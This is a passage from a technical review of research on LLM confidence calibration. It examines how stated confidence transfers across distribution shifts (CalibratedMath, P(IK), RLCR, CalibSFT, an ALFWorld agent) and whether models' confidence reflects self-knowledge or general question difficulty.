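CALIBER had the lowest calibration error at both sizes, but its lead was clear only for the smaller model. Its accuracy was 0.9 points below that of correctness-only training at 7B and 1.6 points below at 30B. At 30B, the model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had almost the same calibration error as CALIBER, but its AUROC was near chance, apparently because it had learned to state about the same confidence on every question. All the errors in the table may be somewhat too low, because Finlay and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report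 results.

To test whether matching the targets matters, Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the two targets swapped. For the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower calibration error on the mathematics questions, 0.024 against CALIBER's 0.028, so CALIBER's advantage there must come from something other than matched targets, perhaps from stating two confidences or from the separate first stage. For the larger model, swapping raised the error from 0.022 to 0.087. The training schedule may explain some of that increase, since they describe a first stage of 400 steps for the swapped version, while the larger CALIBER model had only 100. Matched targets had a more consistent advantage on questions unlike the training data.

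## What happens when evaluation tasks differ from training tasks

A model that has learned to state its confidence on one set of questions will usually have to answer others. A difference between the training and evaluation questions is called a distribution shift. The questions can differ in content (trivia instead of arithmetic), format (free text instead of lettered options) or base rate (how often the model answers correctly). Most real shifts combine all three. The base rate needs separate treatment because a change in difficulty alone can make a model look well or badly calibrated on the new questions.

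A new base rate doesn't have to cause miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, and both figures match its accuracy. If the new set contains more easy questions, the model's mean confidence rises along with its accuracy. The trouble starts when nothing in the new questions indicates that the model is doing better. If right answers and wrong answers each get the same spread of confidences as in training, and only the base rate changes from a to a′, a calibrated confidence has to change as follows:

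new odds = old odds × [a′/(1 − a′)] / [a/(1 − a)]

If the base rate of correct answers rises from 26% to 58%, the odds must be multiplied by 3.9, so a confidence of 50% should become 80%. A model cannot calculate that factor without graded examples from the new set.

### From addition to primes and division

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on the Add-subtract set of CalibratedMath, then evaluated it on two other sets, Multi-answer and Multiply-divide, without any training examples from either. The last row of the table is not in their paper but is calculated from their scores using the identity for constant confidence.

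| Source of confidence | Brier score, Multi-answer | Calibration error, Multi-answer | Brier score, Multiply-divide | Calibration error, Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized numbers, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Verbalized words, trained | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True), trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
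| Best constant on Add-subtract | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| Constant at the true base rate (derived) | 0.244 | 0 | 0.146 | 0 |

Verbalized numbers were clearly the best method on Multi-answer and the worst on Multiply-divide, where the untrained answer probability had the best Brier score and trained P(True) had the lowest calibration error. Lin and colleagues conclude that verbalized confidence generalizes reasonably well to both sets and that GPT-3 remains moderately calibrated under a substantial shift. They note that verbalized numbers beat the other two methods on Multi-answer and match the constant baseline on Multiply-divide.

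The constant baseline is weak on Multi-answer, however, because it uses the base rate of the training set rather than of Multi-answer itself. The base rates derived earlier from the published scores are about 26% for Add-subtract, 58% for Multi-answer and 18% for Multiply-divide. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment with Multiply-divide as the training set, which provides a check on these estimates. The constant from that set scored 0.201 on Add-subtract, with a calibration error of 0.085, and 0.401 on Multi-answer, with an error of 0.395. Those scores imply base rates of 26% and 57%, close to the earlier estimates.

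Verbalized numbers beat a constant prediction of the true base rate by only 0.024 on Multi-answer and lose to it by 0.009 on Multiply-divide. Verbalized words lose to the constant on Multi-answer but beat it on Multiply-divide. Answer probability clearly beats the constant on Multiply-divide, by 0.042, although it had no confidence training.

This is a demanding comparison, because setting such a constant requires first grading answers from the evaluation set, and the trained GPT-3 had no such information. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that verbalized confidence "overfits to training" and is underconfident on Multi-answer. They expected the constant baseline to do well on Multiply-divide, where the base rate changes little, and they note that the content and format of the questions did not shift much. Their claim of moderate calibration is fair for verbalized numbers on Multi-answer, but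 it is hard to defend on Multiply-divide, where the average gap of 19 points is larger than the accuracy of 18%.

### Ranking transfers better than the level of confidence

The claim that calibration generalizes combines two questions: whether a model still gives higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right, and whether its confidence is at the right level overall. The Brier score can be split accordingly:

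Brier score = overconfidence² + variance of (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Adding a constant to every confidence so that the mean confidence equals the accuracy removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The published scores are enough to calculate the result if all the calibration error on Multi-answer was underconfidence, but the correction would be smaller if some of it was overconfidence.

| Source of confidence on Multi-answer | Brier score, trained on Add-subtract | With the level corrected | Brier score, trained on Multiply-divide | With the level corrected |
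|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized numbers | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.363 | 0.197 |
| Verbalized words | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.305 | 0.214 |
| P(True) | 0.337 | 0.190 | 0.439 | 0.190 |
| Constant from the training set | 0.341 | 0.244 | 0.401 | 0.245 |

With the level corrected, P(True) does as well as verbalized numbers, and the choice of training set hardly matters for either method. Both seem to contain about the same information about which Multi-answer questions GPT-3 got right. The large differences in the original scores come almost entirely from the level. But the score for answer probability improves only from 0.374 to 0.260, still worse than a constant, probably because the probability also falls when a question has more correct answers.

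Average confidence moved only part of the way to the right level, and only for some methods. After training on Add-subtract, GPT-3's verbalized numbers averaged about 41% on Multi-answer, on the same assumption. That is 15 points above the training base rate, but the right level was 31 points above it. P(True) averaged about 19%, roughly 7 points below the base rate.

Training on Multiply-divide made the shift in base rate larger, with GPT-3 answering 18% of questions correctly on the training tasks and 58% on Multi-answer. Its verbalized numbers then had a calibration error of 0.407 on Multi-answer. Those numbers must have averaged about 17%, so GPT-3 in effect kept the confidence level of its training set. Lin and colleagues explain that confidences above 50% were rare in that training data, whereas most Multi-answer sub-tasks call for them.

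The same model did better on Add-subtract, where the base rate of 26% was closer to the one it had learned. Its Brier score was 0.164 with verbalized words and 0.170 with verbalized numbers, compared with 0.194 for always predicting the true base rate. This is the clearest success for trained verbalized confidence in the suite, though untrained answer probability did better, at 0.155. On both sets with a single correct answer, training gave no better Brier score than using the answer's probability.

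Confidence that is too high or too low on average is easier to fix than confidence that ranks answers poorly. With a question generator like CalibratedMath's, a researcher can grade the model's answers to a batch of new questions, estimate the new base rate of correct answers and shift the confidences to match. This shift doesn't improve a poor ranking because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged.

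### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found the same split across much larger differences in content when they studied P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model will answer correctly. They trained P(IK) on trivia alone, tested it on arithmetic, LAMBADA (a story-completion task) and writing Python functions, and compared it with a version trained on all four tasks. Neither version was trained on GSM8K's word problems. The table shows the results for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters.

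| Evaluation task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

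After training on trivia, P(IK) separated the arithmetic questions the model could answer from the rest even better than it did for trivia. But its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the version also trained on arithmetic. P(IK) was mostly too low on unfamiliar tasks. On story completion, it was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get.

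Training on more kinds of task made the model's confidences better at separating the problems it got right from those it got wrong on GSM8K, a new task, but the confidences went from mostly too low to too high. The low Brier scores on GSM8K are weak evidence of good calibration, since the model got most of the problems wrong and P(IK) was low for them.

P(IK) also transferred to a change in format. Kadavath and colleagues trained it on questions alone, then tested it on questions preceded by relevant text. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On GSM8K, partial solutions raised P(IK), and those showing more of the working raised it more. Incorrect hints raised it less than correct ones.

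### Reinforcement learning on unseen benchmarks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test the previous section's training methods on much broader shifts, such as from mathematics to trivia and reading comprehension. A constant confidence of 50% gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on any set of questions, so every method should at least score below that. The table averages each study's results over its unseen benchmarks. These benchmarks differ between studies, so only rows with the same study, model and training data are directly comparable.

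| Study and model | Trained on | Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | HotpotQA | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| | Mathematics | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | Mathematics | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
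| | Mathematics | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | Mathematics | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| | Mathematics | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On unseen tasks, RLCR, which adds a Brier score to the reward, roughly halves the calibration error left by training on correctness alone. But in all four cases where the model trained on mathematics, RLCR's Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score a user would get by ignoring the stated confidence and writing down 50% every time. The stated confidence still helped to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.69, so much of the error again came from confidence being too high or too low overall.

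RLCR trained on HotpotQA is the most successful example of transfer. Damani and colleagues trained three models this way, and all three beat the 0.25 standard, with scores of 0.21 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.22 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. Their version of HotpotQA removes none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the training questions range from answerable to nearly impossible, and this variety might help. But the choice of evaluation benchmarks could explain much of the success, because Lee and Lee also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA and measured a score of 0.27 on mathematics and factual questions.

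Comparing calibration error before and after a shift can be misleading when accuracy also changes. Qwen3-8B seems better calibrated on unfamiliar questions, with an error of 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.17 on the unseen benchmarks. But its accuracy was also higher on the unseen benchmarks, at 65.6% against 61.8%, and higher accuracy by itself reduces an overconfident model's calibration error.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers: the model reasons about its uncertainty, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves in training, and the same model both answers and judges. They tested only the first. Writing out an analysis of uncertainty helped, but the choice of reward mattered far more. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on unseen tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its error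 from 0.46 to 0.39.

The results for separate classifiers are consistent with the third reason. The second model that judges the first one's answers had a better AUROC than RLCR on mathematics, but on unseen tasks its AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, below RLCR's 0.60. Lee and Lee found a steeper drop for a separate estimator of Qwen3-8B's confidence, from 0.83 on mathematics to 0.57 on other tasks. RL-ARC also had an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics, but it dropped only to 0.69 on the other tasks.

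RL-ARC's improvement over RLCR is harder to interpret. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered calibration error on unseen tasks from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely above chance. The improvement may come from lower stated confidence overall. As the previous section showed, RL-ARC's reward favors stating less than the true probability, which helps any overconfident model. Testing the reward's two added terms separately supports this explanation. Calibration error was 0.15 with only the penalty on wrong answers and 0.21, no better than RLCR's, with only the term for right answers. For Qwen3-8B, however, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

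CalibSFT, the supervised stage that teaches a model to use the whole confidence scale, had a more consistent effect. Wang and colleagues combined it with five reinforcement learning methods and evaluated each on eight unseen benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension. Adding CalibSFT lowered the Brier scores of all five methods, from 0.251–0.455 to 0.217–0.239. AUROC rose for every method, though by less than one point for one of them.

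Even so, much of the benefit did not transfer beyond mathematics. With CalibSFT and RLCR, calibration error rose from 0.086 on mathematics to 0.182 on the unseen benchmarks, and AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.713. The correlation between a benchmark's accuracy and the model's mean confidence on it was 0.96 for mathematics and 0.73 for the unseen benchmarks. Without CalibSFT, the correlation on the unseen benchmarks was 0.51.

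### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

The evidence only partly supports the idea that supervised training memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning nearly halved Qwen3-8B's calibration error on unseen benchmarks, from 0.469 to 0.255. But it also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model's confidence became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning then raised AUROC above its original value with four of the five methods.

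Supervised training can also make a model's answers less accurate. Damani and colleagues added a short supervised stage before RLCR on mathematics. It used 500 of the model's solutions, each paired with an analysis of its uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model had the best calibration on unseen tasks, with a calibration error of 0.18, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 47.8% for the model before either stage. They suspect the supervised stage erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

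Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about answer probability in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of one of two tasks. The first task was CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with the science questions of OpenBookQA as the unseen set. The second was labelling prompts from an OpenAI moderation dataset as safe or unsafe. Its unseen set was XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous. The table gives calibration errors averaged over the three models.

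| Training | CommonsenseQA (trained) | OpenBookQA (unseen) | OpenAI Moderation (trained) | XSTest (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.123 | 0.193 | 0.189 |
| Supervised, on the right answers | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning, correctness only | 0.187 | 0.077 | 0.113 | 0.153 |
| Share of wrong answers after reinforcement learning | 0.202 | 0.089 | 0.115 | 0.154 |
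| Reinforcement learning with corrected answer probabilities | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.103 |

Supervised training gave much lower calibration errors than ordinary reinforcement learning, on both familiar and unseen sets. The models trained by reinforcement learning reason before they answer, and then almost always give their answer a probability close to 1. As the table shows, their calibration error therefore nearly equals their share of wrong answers on all four sets, so it can change with difficulty even if their confidence doesn't. The error fell from CommonsenseQA to OpenBookQA because the new questions were easier, and rose from OpenAI Moderation to XSTest because the new prompts were harder.

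The supervised models answered without reasoning first, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues partly avoid this problem by modifying reinforcement learning. When the model's answer is wrong, they train the probabilities of the options at the final token towards equality, and when it is right, they train the probability of the chosen option towards 1. Their models still reason before answering, and they kept most or all of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning. Their calibration on the unseen datasets was close to that of the supervised models, better on OpenBookQA and slightly worse on XSTest.

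These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Yaldiz and colleagues changed the questions but kept the answer format, and they compared the methods by accuracy and calibration error. Wang and colleagues moved from mathematics to very different tasks and found that supervised training was weak at ranking, though their supervised model's calibration error did improve.

### Words against numbers

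Lin and colleagues report that verbalized words and numbers perform similarly on CalibratedMath, but the scores differ more than that suggests. After training on Add-subtract, numbers did better on Multi-answer and words did better on Multiply-divide. After training on Multiply-divide, words did better on both evaluation sets. Words therefore did better in three of four comparisons, but this could easily depend on chance in training because each combination has only one score.

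Wang and colleagues compared formats on a larger scale, training Qwen3-8B with RLCR to state either "low", "medium" or "high", an integer from 0 to 9, or a probability with two decimals. On mathematics, words had the highest calibration error, 0.177, and probabilities the lowest, 0.141. On the unseen benchmarks the order reversed, with 0.241 for words, 0.263 for integers and 0.328 for probabilities. (The error for probabilities differs slightly from the one in their main results.)

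On the unseen benchmarks, words were worse than probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.642 versus 0.687), so the reversal doesn't mean that words carry over better. The order may have reversed because each word stands for one fixed probability. If "high" stands for less than 0.95, a model that uses words can't be as overconfident as one that writes 0.95, which limits its error on hard questions. After CalibSFT, which reduced overconfidence in all formats, words had the highest error on the unseen benchmarks.

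Using a fixed conversion from words to probabilities is also a weakness, because models may use the same word differently on different tasks. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how often each model was right when it used each phrase. When GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, it was right 20 times out of 31, so they assigned the phrase a confidence of 64.5%. They tested seven models on seven datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law, and then used the measured values as confidence estimates on new questions.

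The average calibration error was 0.082 when the new questions came from the same dataset and 0.177 when they came from a different one. The latter was slightly worse than the 0.166 that the models achieved by stating a number. For six of the seven models, phrases with values from another dataset were less well calibrated than stated numbers. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, so a phrase associated with high accuracy on one dataset was often associated with relatively low accuracy on another.

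The low error within a dataset is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that chose its phrases at random would achieve it too. Each phrase would be right about as often as the model was on the whole dataset, so the values measured for the phrases would have a calibration error near zero on new questions from that dataset. Yet the phrases would contain no information about any single answer. Liu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a phrase closely followed the model's accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. Much of a phrase's value therefore reflects the base rate, which changes with the dataset.

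More accurate models used their confidence phrases more consistently. Across the seven models, the correlation between accuracy and the variation in a phrase's value was −0.88. GPT-4o's error rose only from 0.086 within a dataset to 0.118 across datasets, but its error was lower still, at 0.076, when it stated a number.

### An agent that learned how often it fails

The base rate can largely determine a result even when the training and evaluation tasks come from the same environment. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent chooses an action and states its confidence that it will eventually complete the task. The reward includes a calibration term based on the Brier score or a variant of it, and Hathidara compared four versions.

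Over all steps, calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara notes that much of the drop in both scores came from the agent learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, because the agent completed about 20% of its tasks and failed attempts usually run for many more steps than successful ones. Mean confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8.2% and 16.3%.

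By the identity for constant confidence, an agent that always stated 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, the same as the worst of the four trained versions. The best version improved the score by 0.206, and always stating 5.7% would have improved it by 0.196, about 95% as much.

The agent learned more than the base rate, and this is clearer in the first three steps of each attempt. Of those steps, 20.1% belonged to successful attempts, so always predicting 20.1% would give a Brier score of 0.161. The trained versions scored between 0.137 and 0.157, and training raised AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, though for one version the gain was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

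Hathidara separated two skills that a single AUROC combines: telling tasks the agent usually completes from tasks it usually fails, and telling successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task. Training improved the ranking of tasks from the first step, where AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. It did not detectably improve the ranking of attempts at the same task, where AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards.

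Hathidara repeated the training with a fresh agent in a second environment, the text adventures of TextWorld. This agent also became better at telling apart attempts at the same task. Its AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. Because each agent trained and worked in a single environment, its learned base rate remained roughly right. An agent that had learned on ALFWorld to expect failure would start out badly underconfident in an environment where it usually succeeds, much as GPT-3 did when it went from division to naming primes.

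## What a trained model's confidence is based on

Whether a model's confidence stays calibrated on new tasks depends on what the model learned to base it on. A trained model may simply convert its answer probabilities into words. It may rely on surface signs of difficulty, such as how many digits the numbers have, which would mislead it on tasks where long numbers are easy. Or it may use information about its own chance of success, which could still help on tasks it never saw in training. Lin and colleagues tested all three explanations on CalibratedMath and concluded that training teaches GPT-3 to express uncertainty it already had about its answers.

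### Answer probabilities

Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 must be using more than its answer probabilities when it verbalizes its confidence. If it merely restated those probabilities, verbalized confidence and answer probability should do well and badly on the same questions. But the two methods' Brier scores on the sub-tasks of Multiply-divide were only moderately correlated, and verbalized confidence did better than answer probability on Multi-answer.

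The correlation is a weak test because it compares scores, not confidences. Two unrelated methods can have correlated scores because some sub-tasks are easier to score well on. Scores can also change without any new information, as they would if a model halved all its answer probabilities. The Multi-answer result is better evidence, since verbalized numbers kept their lead there after the previous section's correction for average confidence.

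In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Gemma 3 27B, as it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They changed its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token, and measured whether the stated confidence changed. Changes at the line break right after the answer had the most effect in layers 21 to 25. At the token just before the stated confidence, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. When they copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

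Gemma therefore seems to form its confidence just after the answer and retrieve it later. The activations at the line break explained much of the variation in stated confidence that answer probabilities did not. This is good evidence that stated confidence isn't simply copied from those probabilities, at least in Gemma, which had no special confidence training in this study. But it doesn't show that the additional information in the activations is accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

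### Surface signs of difficulty

Lin and colleagues tested whether simple rules could explain GPT-3's results by fitting a logistic regression to the Add-subtract labels, using only the number of digits, the operator and the number format. They also trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict whether an answer was right. Its input was an embedding, a list of numbers representing the question and GPT-3's answer.

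| Source of confidence | Brier score, Multi-answer | Calibration error, Multi-answer | Brier score, Multiply-divide | Calibration error, Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, verbalized words | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Regression on surface signs | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.142 |

The comparison uses the version of GPT-3 that states its confidence in words. Its Brier score is better than the regression's by only 0.007 on Multi-answer and by 0.050 on Multiply-divide. The version that states its confidence in numbers has a larger lead over the regression on Multi-answer, 0.077, but a smaller one on Multiply-divide, 0.022.

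On Multi-answer, the regression failed mainly because its average confidence was too low. Its calibration error of 0.312 nearly equals the gap in base rate between the training set and Multi-answer, so its confidence probably stayed near the training average. Correcting the average, again assuming that all the error was underconfidence, gives the regression a Brier score of 0.200, compared with 0.232 for verbalized words and 0.193 for verbalized numbers. Digits, operator and format therefore seem to separate easy from hard Multi-answer questions about as well as GPT-3's stated confidence did. GPT-3 did better because it raised its average confidence on a set it found easier.

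The case against surface signs is stronger on Multiply-divide. Even with its average corrected, the regression could score no better than 0.143, while verbalized words scored 0.127 without any correction. But the regression was trained only on addition and subtraction, so it had no data on how hard multiplication is. GPT-3 could have learned from its original training text that multiplication is harder than addition, without any information about its own mistakes.

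The probe may have relied on surface features too. Its embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to judge how similar texts are, and such embeddings probably represent the type of question and the rough size of the numbers.

Finally, Lin and colleagues note that 50 examples in a prompt made GPT-3 almost as well calibrated as fine-tuning did, though 50 examples can't cover even half of add-subtract's 109 sub-tasks. They argue that GPT-3 could hardly have learned new features from so few examples, so it must already have had features related to confidence. That is plausible, but features that track which calculations are generally hard would be enough to explain the result.

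The training labels also favor general difficulty as the basis for GPT-3's confidence, because a model that learned them perfectly would state only GPT-3's average accuracy on each kind of question. The claim that GPT-3 "expresses its own uncertainty" is therefore only partly supported. GPT-3 learned roughly how often it succeeds on different kinds of question, and it probably used more than digits, operators and format to do so. The tests don't show that it could tell which of its answers to similar questions were wrong. Lin and colleagues also call their evidence for pre-existing features tentative.

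### Hard questions and likely mistakes

Judging that a question is hard is different from judging that one will get it wrong, but the two judgments usually agree, so researchers need data on which they differ. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used problems from a mathematics competition for school students, with difficulty scores based on the students' results. They trained separate probes to predict the human difficulty scores and each model's own success rate from activations recorded before the models wrote anything.

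Predictions from the activations had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success. A predictor based on word counts reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success. The activations contained information about both, but much more about what people find hard. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with its own success fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort, though noise may explain part of the drop because its success rates came from only five attempts per question. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results still predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did, so at least some of the information was specific to the model.

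A predictor can also do well without access to the model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave only the question to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, far too small to know many of the answers. After training on which questions Llama-3-8B got right and wrong, the encoder predicted whether Llama would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. It could rely on Llama doing better in some subjects than in others, or on yes-or-no questions being easy to guess.

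On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the encoder scored 0.826 and a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888. When the test questions came from subjects absent from the training data, the scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703. The activations contained information the encoder missed, and that information mattered more once the shortcuts were gone. Some of the difference could come from Llama understanding the questions better than a small encoder does, though Seo and colleagues attribute all of it to the model's self-awareness.

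In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each of six models would answer a trivia question correctly, using the model's activations after the question and before any answer. The probes also worked on generated arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86. Predictors trained on the same trivia with embeddings from a separate OpenAI model scored only 0.34 to 0.53 on the arithmetic, though they did slightly better than the probes on trivia for five of the six models. The probes transferred poorly to GSM8K's word problems, where they scored 0.50 to 0.60.

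This is the best evidence here that activations contain a signal of success that isn't tied to one subject. But a text embedding is a weak baseline, and another language model's activations might have worked just as well.

### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

Kadavath and colleagues were already concerned in 2022 that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and Model B on one pass through the same collection plus a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model was then trained to predict P(IK) from its own record on trivia questions.

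| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was only about 6 points more confident on the questions it got right than on those it got wrong. This difference doesn't require access to internal information, because each model had trained on its own record and could have learned from it which topics it was good at.

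In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained each model on each record. The two models predicted A's record equally well, both with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own record better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The researchers call the results mixed but encouraging.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the idea with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models' correctness, probably because it knew more of the right answers. Without the answer, 77.6% of Llama's predictions about itself were correct, compared with 78.2% of Qwen's predictions about Llama. This near-tie is less informative than it looks because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected Llama to succeed would have done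 just as well.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own correctness better than when trained only on its own record (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835), though it had seen about eight times as many examples. The researchers conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that works across models and doesn't rely on introspection.

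Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. The three models they tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If two models mostly fail on the same questions, a probe that reads one model's activations will also predict the other's failures. So the researchers trained probes on all the questions but compared them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

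On full test sets, probes predicting whether a model would answer correctly generally did no better with that model's own activations than with another model's. On the questions where the models differed, the model's own activations were better for all three models on all three factual datasets. When the analysis added a 32-billion-parameter model, using their own activations raised AUROC for the smaller models by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The published percentages imply that the AUROC was only about 0.50 to 0.57, so even a model's own activations barely predicted which of these questions it would get right.

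A model's own activations had no advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, another model's activations usually worked better, though the models differed on only 142 to 216 questions. These results suggest that success in mathematics depends mostly on features of the problem that any capable model can detect. That is directly relevant to CalibratedMath, but the results don't establish whether the same is true of GPT-3, which is much larger and gave its confidence after answering, while the probes used only the question.

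Studies also disagree on whether models can predict aspects of their own behavior other than correctness. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average of other models' predictions about themselves fitted a model's behavior better than its own prediction did (0.35 against 0.24), though averaging gives the other models an advantage by removing noise. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behavior more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer.

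### The same question with a different answer

If a model's confidence reflects whether its answer is right, that confidence should fall when someone replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Kim and Kang, discussed earlier, tested this with the same five chat models. After "Guess:", they inserted either the dataset's correct answer or a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and the tested model wrote only the probability.

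On average, the models gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than the wrong one. They gave it more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. They did give low confidence to absurd answers, averaging 18% for answers that belonged to a different question.

Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and confidence was 11.4 points higher for the dataset's main form than for the first listed alternative, although both are correct. The main form is also closer to what the models write themselves, matching 77% of their own correct answers, compared with 18% for the alternative. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The models were not told who had written the answers,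 so familiarity could explain both results. Kim and Kang also cite *ADVICE*, a 2026 paper by KiJung Seo, Sehun Lim and Taeuk Kim, for the finding that stated confidence can be largely independent of the answer.

The models rated the correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question 55% of the time, counting ties as half. When they rated their own answers to different questions, they placed correct answers above wrong ones 70% of the time (an AUROC of 0.70). The comparison is rough because Kim and Kang chose plausible wrong answers for the same-question test. Still, it suggests that much of these models' ability to rank their answers comes from recognizing which questions are hard. Similarly, training improved how well Hathidara's household agent ranked different tasks, but did not detectably improve how well it ranked attempts at the same task.

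## What synthetic tests cannot show

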